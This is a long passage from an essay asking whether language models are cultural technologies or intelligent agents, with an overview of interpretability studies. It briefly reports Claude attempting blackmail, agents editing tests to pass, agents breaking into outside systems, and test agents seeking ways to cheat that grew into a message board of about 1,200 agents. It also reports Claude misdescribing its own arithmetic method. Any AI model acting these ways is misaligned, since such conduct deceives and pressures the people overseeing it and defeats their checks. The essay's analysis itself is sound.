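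In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) tells three stories about intelligence, involving a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. A golem is a clay creature that comes to life and, in many versions, gets out of control. The Templeton Foundation quotes her as saying that the golem story is "not the correct story" about current systems. In the folk tale about stone soup, a traveller offers to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Farrell and colleagues similarly credit AI's success less to the algorithms than to libraries, the web, and the many people who write, rate and prompt.

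As for a digital child, Yiu and colleagues had already asked whether engineers could build systems that explore the real world out of their own motivation, as children do. In both of Gopnik's tests, a researcher gave the model a puzzle and asked for the answer, so even a perfect score would not show that the model would look for puzzles on its own.

### Agents as stored knowledge put to work

A library catalogue is a poor comparison for software that runs experiments or repairs code by itself. Shalizi and Farrell (2026) extend the view to such systems in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay first published in the *Economist* in October. They reject the description of agents as stochastic parrots, because agents now do far too much for it to fit, as well as the idea that AI will become the "machine god" some enthusiasts expect.

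Their alternative relies on two old books. One is *The House of Intellect* (1959), in which the historian Jacques Barzun distinguished intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, from intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. Inventing the alphabet took repeated acts of intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, while Charlemagne, who was certainly intelligent, never learned it. Shalizi argues that large models offer intellect and not creative intelligence.

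The other book, Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales* (1960), explains how stored material can produce new work. In the 1930s Lord and his teacher Milman Parry recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics lasting many hours. The singers assembled the poems from stock phrases, characters and scenes as they sang, rather than reciting them from memory, so each performance was different. Shalizi and Farrell think a language model does something similar with nearly everything people have written down, including mathematics and computer code.

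On their account, an agent continues a story that includes the results of its own tool calls. If the story is about a mathematician, the next passage may be a proof, which a proof checker then accepts or rejects. The mathematician Nestor Guillen similarly describes AI's success with the Navier–Stokes problem as drawing on the compressed work of earlier mathematicians.

### Role play

Shalizi and Farrell also borrow an explanation of why a model behaves like one character and not another. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out that a chatbot's hidden instructions usually describe a helpful assistant. The model continues the text as that character would, but it can switch to a different role if the conversation starts to resemble a different kind of story.

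Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object normally sticks to it, but a chatbot that has only been told to think of one has not chosen anything. It just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is not alive, is smaller than a car and belongs in a kitchen. When asked to reveal the object, it names a kettle. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a saucepan, which fits just as well. They think a chatbot's character is equally unsettled, and that many characters remain possible until the conversation rules them out.

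They note that a system could easily avoid the problem by writing the object down in a private monologue, and many current models do write one before they reply. The paper also deals mainly with models that haven't yet had reinforcement learning. Later training makes some characters much more likely than others, so today's chatbots are probably less changeable than the models the paper describes.

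According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot acts, but not on its own behalf. They concede that the distinction begins to look "a little moot" once its role play has real effects, for example through email. Shalizi and Farrell use the same role-play account to explain how agents go wrong, including cases where they broke into outside computer systems. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, its developer Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Role play explains that case well, but it explains less about an agent that edits the tests to make them pass, since reinforcement learning can reward this directly, without a character for the agent to copy.

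### Does the view separate models from people?

Human thinkers also depend on inherited culture. A mathematician working alone uses notation, definitions and theorems that other people devised, and a novelist uses plots older than print. Farrell and colleagues agree, and suggest that learning from others is the secret of the human species' success. They reply that people would have had nothing to pass on if individuals had not also been able to discover things for themselves.

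That shows that humanity needs innovators, but it doesn't show that every intelligent being must be one. Most people add very little to mathematics or literature, but we still consider them intelligent agents rather than a cultural technology. The defenders therefore need a difference between models and ordinary people, not only between models and geniuses. This is why Gopnik's work with children is so important to their case, and why the newer results weaken it.

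Another objection is that a library does not act on the results it gets, whereas the agent that fixed the leap-year bug changed its repair when a test failed. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that language models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does, and that they are not reasoning or planning systems. The later essay on agents treats feedback as central, which is hard to reconcile with such an absolute claim.

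The defenders can reply that markets respond to results too. When coffee runs short, its price goes up, and nobody needs to suppose the market wants anything. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi say that markets and bureaucracies have nothing that could reasonably count as intentions, though people have often treated them as if they did. Shalizi also describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first ran their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, in 1956. They had no computer available yet, so Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students proved theorems together, each only following the instructions on an index card for one part of the program.

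These examples show that a system can respond to results, or prove a theorem, without intending to. But they don't show that AI agents only pass on information. In 2023, Yiu and colleagues distinguished technologies that pass on information from systems that "intervene on the external world and generate new information about it". An agent that changes a program and runs it to see what happens does the second, whether or not it has intentions. Yiu and colleagues themselves said that some reinforcement learning systems came closer to seeking the truth than language models did, and developers have since combined reinforcement learning with language models.

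Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the library view and then raise a problem for it about names. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because its author did, and a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text in a similar way. But they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

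Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough, and for them this counts as evidence that models have intentions. A defender of the library view can reply that readers supply the reference. They can also reply, as the twenty-questions example suggests, that the model may not have settled on anyone when it produced the name. Researchers could check this by stopping after the first fact and asking many times who Marion Starlight is. Varied answers would show that there was no settled intention at that point, while a nearly constant answer of Robespierre would be harder for defenders of the library view to explain.

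### What would count against the view?

Shalizi and Farrell wrote their essay after AI agents had solved major open problems in mathematics, and they present this as something their view explains. A reader could fairly ask whether any achievement would count against it. Shalizi comments in a footnote that markets and scientific disciplines accomplish things no individual mind could. He isn't sure whether cultural traditions do, and says he has no idea what such feats would be for large models. If a cultural technology can outdo every individual, superhuman performance alone would not refute the view.

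Part of the view is that models learn from human text and connect their users with the people who wrote it, which would remain true however capable the models became. Farrell and Shalizi point out that researchers with access to a model and its training data can trace an output back to particular source texts. This part of the view is therefore testable to some extent. If the useful steps in a model's answers depended mainly on its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and only slightly on human documents, calling the model a summary of human culture would be misleading.

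The claim that models are not agents is easier to test, because Farrell and colleagues list what agents have and models lack. Current agents can already act on the world through software and respond to what happens, at least while they are running. They are weaker at making lasting revisions to what they have learned, since their weights normally stay fixed during use. Setting new goals would be the hardest condition to meet. If a system picked a question that nobody had asked it, ran experiments to answer it and kept what it learned, Farrell and colleagues would have to call it an agent by their own list, even if everything it knew at the start came from human text.

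Defenders reply more broadly that they want to change which questions people study. Thinking of models as a social technology directs attention to who gains and loses from them, and to whether they make culture more uniform. These are good questions, but people can ask them without denying that models are agents. Farrell and colleagues write only that models should not be viewed "primarily" as intelligent agents. A model could be both an agent and a cultural technology, just as a human librarian is an agent who passes on what other people know.

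## The view that current systems are intelligent agents

Some researchers think that current AI systems are already intelligent agents. They give four main arguments. First, the systems can do a very wide range of tasks. Second, predicting text very well seems to require modelling what the text is about. Third, attributing goals and beliefs to the systems is often the best way to predict what they will do. Fourth, if agency comes in degrees, the systems seem to have some of it.

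### Breadth

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They compared these models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. In their view, a model could likewise be general long before it was reliable.

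Their standard is competent performance at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, that someone can pose and answer in words, and that has a measurable result. Earlier AI systems each did one thing. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and Deep Blue played chess. The 2023 models covered almost any topic, dozens of languages, and many kinds of task and input. They could also take on a task that a user had just described, such as finding "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, like "give" and "take". No engineer had to plan for that task, whereas Deep Blue's engineers had to know that it would play chess.

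Some critics say that a system must work in a particular way to count as intelligent, for instance by manipulating symbols according to logical rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that passing a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, people should improve the test. Other critics predict that neural networks will never pass such tests, and they are wrong if one does. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that many tests weren't good enough. Models passed law and medical exams without being fit to practise, partly because their training was so close to the exam questions. They also suggest that some people resist the idea of AGI because they want humans to be special or feel economically threatened, which may be true but doesn't affect whether those people are right.

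In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the case again with much better models as evidence. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and they don't require a humanlike way of thinking.

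They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the middle includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that leading models have reached the middle tier, and think it unfair to demand the highest because few people would pass. AI systems have since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda.

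Most of their replies to objections compare models with people. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. When critics object that models have no bodies, they answer that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Models also need far more examples than children do, but they point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. The chess comparison is the weakest. It shows that a slow learner can end up equally skilled, but learning is itself one of the cognitive tasks that people do. An employer expects a new employee to be better at the job after a year, whereas a model's weights normally stay the same however long people use it.

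The definition also needs to specify which tasks count. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Chen and colleagues would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated well by radio. But people can control a body and such an alien could not, so it might lack general intelligence by the original definition.

Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals. Chen and colleagues reply that an Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. They concede that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. So if their argument succeeds, it shows that models are intelligent but leaves open whether they are agents in the philosophical sense.

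Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text already explains their behaviour, so nobody needs to infer intelligence. To establish general intelligence, researchers would have to find behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. But people would fail that test too if neuroscience were complete, because neural mechanisms also produce human utterances, as Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing*. The mechanism in models is also less well known than Vannacci suggests. Engineers know how training works and what arithmetic the computer does, but Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

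### Whether general AI has arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

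Some people who expect AGI soon don't think it is here yet. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term, distinguishes minimal from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI could do everything human minds can, including exceptional achievements such as developing new scientific theories.

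Legg rejected the September claims as premature, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He stood by his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

Legg's minimal standard is close to the one that Chen and colleagues use, so their disagreement is at least partly about what models can do. The models' uneven abilities make this hard to settle. AGI Society lists OpenAI's results for Astra, which include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software. Few people could solve any of those mathematics problems, but office workers use software every day. Someone who judges a system by the hardest things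 it can do will declare AGI earlier than someone who checks whether it can do all the ordinary ones. *A Definition of AGI*, a proposal from a large group of researchers, requires both the versatility and the proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Even Agüera y Arcas now writes about AGI partly as something still to come. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model.

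### What good prediction requires

The argument from prediction is meant to explain why training on text would produce intelligence. Suppose someone in a story puts a coin under one of three cups in a row, and then swaps pairs of cups twenty times. The story ends by revealing whether the coin is on the left, in the middle or on the right. There are three possible swaps at each step, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences.

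A network that doesn't follow the coin can do little better than give each of the three words a probability of one third, for an average penalty of 1.10. A network that updates the coin's position after every swap can give the right word a probability close to 100%, which reduces the penalty almost to zero. It only needs to store which of three positions the coin is in, which takes far less space than storing billions of stories. Training therefore favours a network that follows the coin.

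The argument extends to anything people write about. Working out who committed the murder helps a model predict the name given at the end of a detective story. Modeling the author also helps. If someone who misunderstands compound interest is explaining a loan, the next figure will probably be wrong, and a good predictor has to expect that particular wrong figure. A model might therefore have the information to answer correctly and still answer incorrectly, because the text so far reads as if written by someone who would get it wrong.

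This is a good reason to expect some modelling of the world, but it doesn't show how much any given system does. The argument applies to systems that predict text well enough, and no system predicts text perfectly. If only one token in a million depended on following a coin, learning to follow it would reduce the average penalty by about one millionth, and training might achieve larger reductions elsewhere. A rule that works for only two or three swaps might also predict nearly as well, since few texts describe twenty.

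Researchers also disagree about what counts as a model of the world. Chen and colleagues require only the ability to predict what would happen under different circumstances, such as where the coin would have ended up without the fifth swap of the cups. Chai and Railton think the layered patterns in language models can support answers to such "what if?" questions, but describe the ability as still relatively shallow. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey several philosophical theories of representation. On an informational theory, a state inside the network represents the coin's position if it carries information about that position. On a structural theory, the relations between the network's states must match the relations between the positions. Researchers can look for both the information and the matching relations inside a network.

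Even a perfect model of the world would not make a system an agent. A weather simulation models storms in great detail without trying to cause one. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat whether a system has dispositions to act as a separate question from whether it has internal representations. They consider the evidence that AI models have minds inconclusive.

### Goals and beliefs as the best explanation

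The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, a way to decide whether a system has goals and beliefs without first finding them inside it. An observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If these predictions are reliable, Dennett says, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

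Dennett's paper *Real Patterns* (1991) answers the objection that this makes beliefs a matter of how people choose to talk. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item. The description can be useful even if it gets some items wrong. He imagined a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer could predict the computer's moves by calculating every square at every step. Someone who knew chess could usually predict them with a tiny fraction of the effort by asking what a good player would do, and anyone who didn't notice that pattern would miss something about the grid.

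Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls while repairing the date form. The description "It is trying to make the tests pass, and it thinks the fault is in this file" is much shorter than a list of the calls. An observer can also use this description to predict that the agent will search for the file if a colleague moves it, and will open a different file if a test shows that the fault is elsewhere.

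Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* describes a more surprising case from July 2026, based on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The test's makers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One noticed that other agents were using the same store of downloaded software, and left a request for help in the names of items there. This grew into a message board that about 1,200 agents eventually joined.

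The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Cheung quotes, takes such incidents as proof that AI can have wants. By a want he means only outward behaviour that can reasonably be seen as fulfilling aims, and he makes no claim about felt urges. In that sense he is right about the agents. "It wants to pass and can't do so alone" explains the request for help better than any description of its tokens does. But Dennett's test is about prediction, which is harder than explaining behaviour afterwards. Few observers would have predicted a message board, but anyone who knew the agents' aim could have predicted that they would keep trying.

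*AI Wellbeing* applies the same approach to language agents, which are language models in a scaffold that stores their memories and plans. One of its examples is an agent whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable as having them. They would ask whether all of the agent's behaviour, including what it would do in other circumstances, makes sense as the pursuit of that goal.

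This condition is harder to meet with a language model than with a person or an animal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that changing a model's input text easily changes what it seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user writes that it is 1950 and the model replies that nobody has walked on the Moon, the model may have formed a false belief or may be playing a role. A particular run of an agent, whose instructions and earlier results stay in view, is therefore a better candidate for having beliefs than the model in general. A coding agent may have a stable goal for six hours even if the model it runs on has no stable goals.

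Another problem is that the standard is easy to meet. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and they do not claim that models are conscious or intelligent. Someone who accepts interpretationism can therefore say that a coding agent wants to fix the bug and mean much less than most people would.

Some philosophers also want evidence beyond behaviour. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attempts to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour alone have gradually lost favour to programmes like the philosopher David Lewis's, which proposed to infer them from all the physical facts about a system. Language models suit this approach unusually well because researchers can read every weight and record every calculation. Finding that an agent had one internal state that tracked whether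 the tests were passing and another that ranked possible outcomes would greatly strengthen the case for ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Failing to find such states would be less conclusive, because a system could behave exactly as if it had a belief without storing it anywhere researchers could easily recognise.

### Degrees of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung accepts Dennett's test as a minimum and adds requirements for more advanced agency. He describes a system's agency as a profile along five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to a plain chatbot without tools, a coding agent and a human employee. Dung himself comments on chatbots, and the other two columns are extrapolated from his criteria.

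| | Chatbot | Coding agent | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: its replies usually serve the request | Higher: it changes its approach when an edit fails | High: compares outcomes and drops work that has become pointless |
| Autonomy | Acts only after a prompt | Usually needs a trigger, then continues alone | Starts things unasked and keeps learning |
| Effect on the world | Only through people who read its replies | Changes software directly, often under supervision | Acts directly on objects and people |
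| Long-term planning | Limited, especially if nothing carries over between chats | Many dependent steps, sometimes with notes for later runs | Months or years |
| Acting for reasons | Disputed | Disputed, with more behaviour to examine | Yes |

Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency overall than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent therefore has more agency than the chatbot, and the employee has more than either. But the chatbot and the coding agent may run on the same model. Much of the difference in agency comes from the scaffold, so it makes little sense to ask how much agency a set of weights has by itself.

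Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it seeks out some state in many situations and restores it after a disturbance. A pocket calculator does not qualify because it seeks no such state. At a higher level of goal-directedness, a system represents how good different outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, and chooses the action with the best expected result, whereas a system that acts from habit has only learned which actions tend to work.

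Researchers distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals by making a reward less attractive. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food and later, away from the lever, learns to associate that food with sickness. If it presses less as soon as it returns to the lever, it was acting for the sake of the food. If it presses as much as before, it was acting from habit. A similar experiment could let a coding agent discover, halfway through repairing a date form, that the company deleted the form last month. An agent that stopped and reported this would pass. The experimenters should not tell the agent to stop in such cases, because then it might only be following an instruction.

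Autonomy is the least satisfactory of the five dimensions. Dung says ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it starts only when someone sends a prompt. But an engineer could schedule a coding agent to start every morning and look for bugs, and we would learn very little about the agent from that. His requirement for high autonomy is more informative, since it concerns how far a system relies on what it has learned about the world and whether it can develop goals that its designer didn't give it.

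A low score on one dimension doesn't rule out agency. Dung's example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes and so has almost no direct effect on the world, but may be as capable as anyone of planning and acting for reasons.

Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension. Dung requires the system to have beliefs that it can combine with different goals and revise in light of evidence. He also suggests that it should be able to reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them. The agent in the leap-year example revised something in light of evidence when it corrected its rule after the test for 1900 failed. Many current agents also write out reasons before acting and sometimes reject them, but this counts only if those reasons affect what they do.

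Frankish uses a simpler test for conversation. People ask questions because they want to know something and believe the listener may know it. If a coding agent asks which country's date format to use, and then writes different code depending on the reply, its question at least served the same purpose as a person's would have.

Chai and Railton also describe agency as a profile, but theirs has seven capacities, including the ability to learn when an outcome differs from what the system expected. They count a robotic vacuum cleaner as an agent with a low agency profile. Both accounts make it hard to defend the claim that a coding agent has no agency, or that it has as much as its user. Neither account settles whether the goals a coding agent pursues are its own.

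### A machine that looks everything up

These arguments rely heavily on behaviour, but the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that behaves perfectly without any intelligence. Its programmers fix a maximum length for a conversation, list every possible conversation of that length, and keep only those in which one side's contributions are sensible. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next reply. It could pass any typed test that fits within that length, but all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

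The usual reply is that nobody could build it. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could in principle face this many texts of only 100 tokens:

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most of these are nonsense, but even if only two tokens were sensible at each position, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sensible texts. To store them all, the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, would have to fit about three billion billion texts in each weight. The training data couldn't supply them either, since a collection of three trillion tokens contains at most three trillion passages of 100 tokens. A model can memorise some passages, but when it responds sensibly to a long, new request, it can't be finding that request in a list.

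The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this reply misses the point. The machine was meant to show that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence, and it shows this however large it would have to be. He says it is then an open question how small an unintelligent system with good output could be, and that language models show it can be quite small. His conclusion about language models assumes the disputed claim that they are unintelligent. But he is right that how a system produces its answers matters. He compares inferring intelligence from good output to recognising fruit in a grocery shop. A quick look is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that people have been making convincing imitations.

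Block's machine is a stronger objection to some of the four arguments than to others. It refutes Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that passing a good enough test must settle the matter, at least if the test considers only answers. Chen and colleagues can treat behaviour as strong evidence rather than proof, and the machine gives little reason to doubt that evidence because nobody could build it. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to accept that the machine would have beliefs or add a condition about what happens inside it. Dung's profile is less vulnerable to the objection, because his higher levels of autonomy and planning require learning, and the machine doesn't learn.

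Limited storage strengthens the argument from prediction. A real network has limited storage, so it has to find regularities that cover many texts at once. With unlimited storage, a system could predict the end of every story about cups and coins without tracking the coins.

Those regularities may still be shallow. ELIZA's one-line rule for turning "You hate me" into a question also works for "You envy me" and many other sentences. A template with three blanks, each open to any of 50,000 tokens, would cover 125 trillion inputs. BERT's method of counting shared words gave an answer for any pair of sentences. A large model has room for millions of such rules, which together could produce sensible replies to most new requests. To rule this out, researchers have to find problems on which shallow rules give the wrong answer, or examine how the network computes its correct answers.

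## What models compute when they answer

Researchers have looked inside networks and worked out at least part of how they compute their answers on a few tasks, but still have no such explanation for most of what models do.

### How researchers look inside

While a language model processes a prompt, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers can record all of these numbers, called activations, but the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

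Researchers can study what a model's activations represent with a probe, a simple formula for recovering some fact from them. In the story about a coin under one of three cups, the fact would be the coin's position after each swap. If the probe works on stories that the researchers didn't use to build it, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

To check whether particular activations affect a model's answer, researchers change them and watch the output. They might take activations from a story in which a coin ends up on the right and insert them while the model processes a story in which it ends up on the left. If the model now answers "right", those activations helped to produce the answer. Researchers can also delete part of the network's activity and see which answers get worse.

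These experiments should give different results for retrieval, shallow rules and general procedures. A model that retrieves stored answers should fail on questions whose answers it hasn't stored. Deleting one of many shallow rules should mainly reduce accuracy on the questions that rule covers, whereas deleting a step of a general procedure should reduce accuracy on nearly all questions.

### A network that learned to add

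In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a very small network to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 + 30 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

The model soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same questions, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

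The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It used several waves, each with a frequency k, and in each wave the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, or 360k/113 degrees. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of that angle. It can then get the cosine and sine for the sum by multiplying and adding:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

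Sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically, because 113 steps always lead back to the starting angle. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Take 100 + 30 with k = 14, so that each step is about 44.6°:

| Number | Angle, after removing full turns | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140.2° | −0.768 | 0.640 |
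| 30 | 258.1° | −0.207 | −0.978 |

The first formula gives (−0.768 × −0.207) − (0.640 × −0.978) ≈ 0.79, and the second gives about 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle for 17.

A single wave isn't quite enough to single out the correct answer. The correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998 because eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full circle. In the wave with k = 35, 25 is nearly opposite 17 and scores −0.99. The network used five main frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

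Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting waves from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five made its predictions much worse, while deleting everything else improved them, reducing the average penalty by 70%. They also removed the cosines and sines of the five waves from the network's last internal layer. The penalty rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

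The network follows a procedure, applying the same multiplications to every pair of numbers. A lookup table of the training answers would have no entries for the roughly 8,900 other questions.

For the first 1,400 passes, though, the network memorised answers and looked them up. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the wave method gradually formed, but accuracy on new questions stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. They faded over the next few thousand passes, largely because the training code kept shrinking the network's weights and the wave method works with smaller ones. Someone who tested only the network's answers at 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised its training examples.

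The procedure is general only within a small range of numbers, since the network can't take even 113 as input. Other networks may solve the same task differently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies simpler networks that also place numbers on circles, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms.

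### Tracing Claude's answers

A commercial language model is far harder to analyse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each of the model's neurons takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features". Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, then tested the diagram by changing features in the original model.

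One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The model had presumably memorised that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, as a person would, but it also combined these facts rather than only recalling the answer as a whole.

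The researchers also studied how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

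This is good evidence that training on the next word can produce a mechanism that prepares for later words. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model didn't plan in the others or whether their tools missed the plan.

For 36 + 59, the model did two calculations at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ended in 5. Only 95 is within five of 92 and ends in 5.

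The second route relies on something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which people also use. The model applied this table even in text that was not presented as an addition problem. In one citation, it had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the same feature for adding 6 and 9 became active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

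Some features also work across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced its "opposite" features with "synonym" features found using an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in all three, so it evidently doesn't store a separate list of opposites for each language.

The study also gives a reason not to trust models' descriptions of their own methods. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which the tracing had not found. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. In another test, when the model had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers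 found no trace of.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they report only successes. Even then, they saw only a small fraction of what the model did. Their copy is imperfect, and it doesn't explain attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later extended the method to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a few hours.

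The examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are. Changing the original model and getting the predicted answer is still strong evidence about each example, because the result doesn't depend on the copy being accurate in every detail.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a less flattering account of how models do arithmetic. The researchers studied four openly available models, including two versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer without writing out any working.

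The researchers replaced some of the network's activations with those from other problems to find which parts mattered. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to explain most of the correct answers. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one became active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even.

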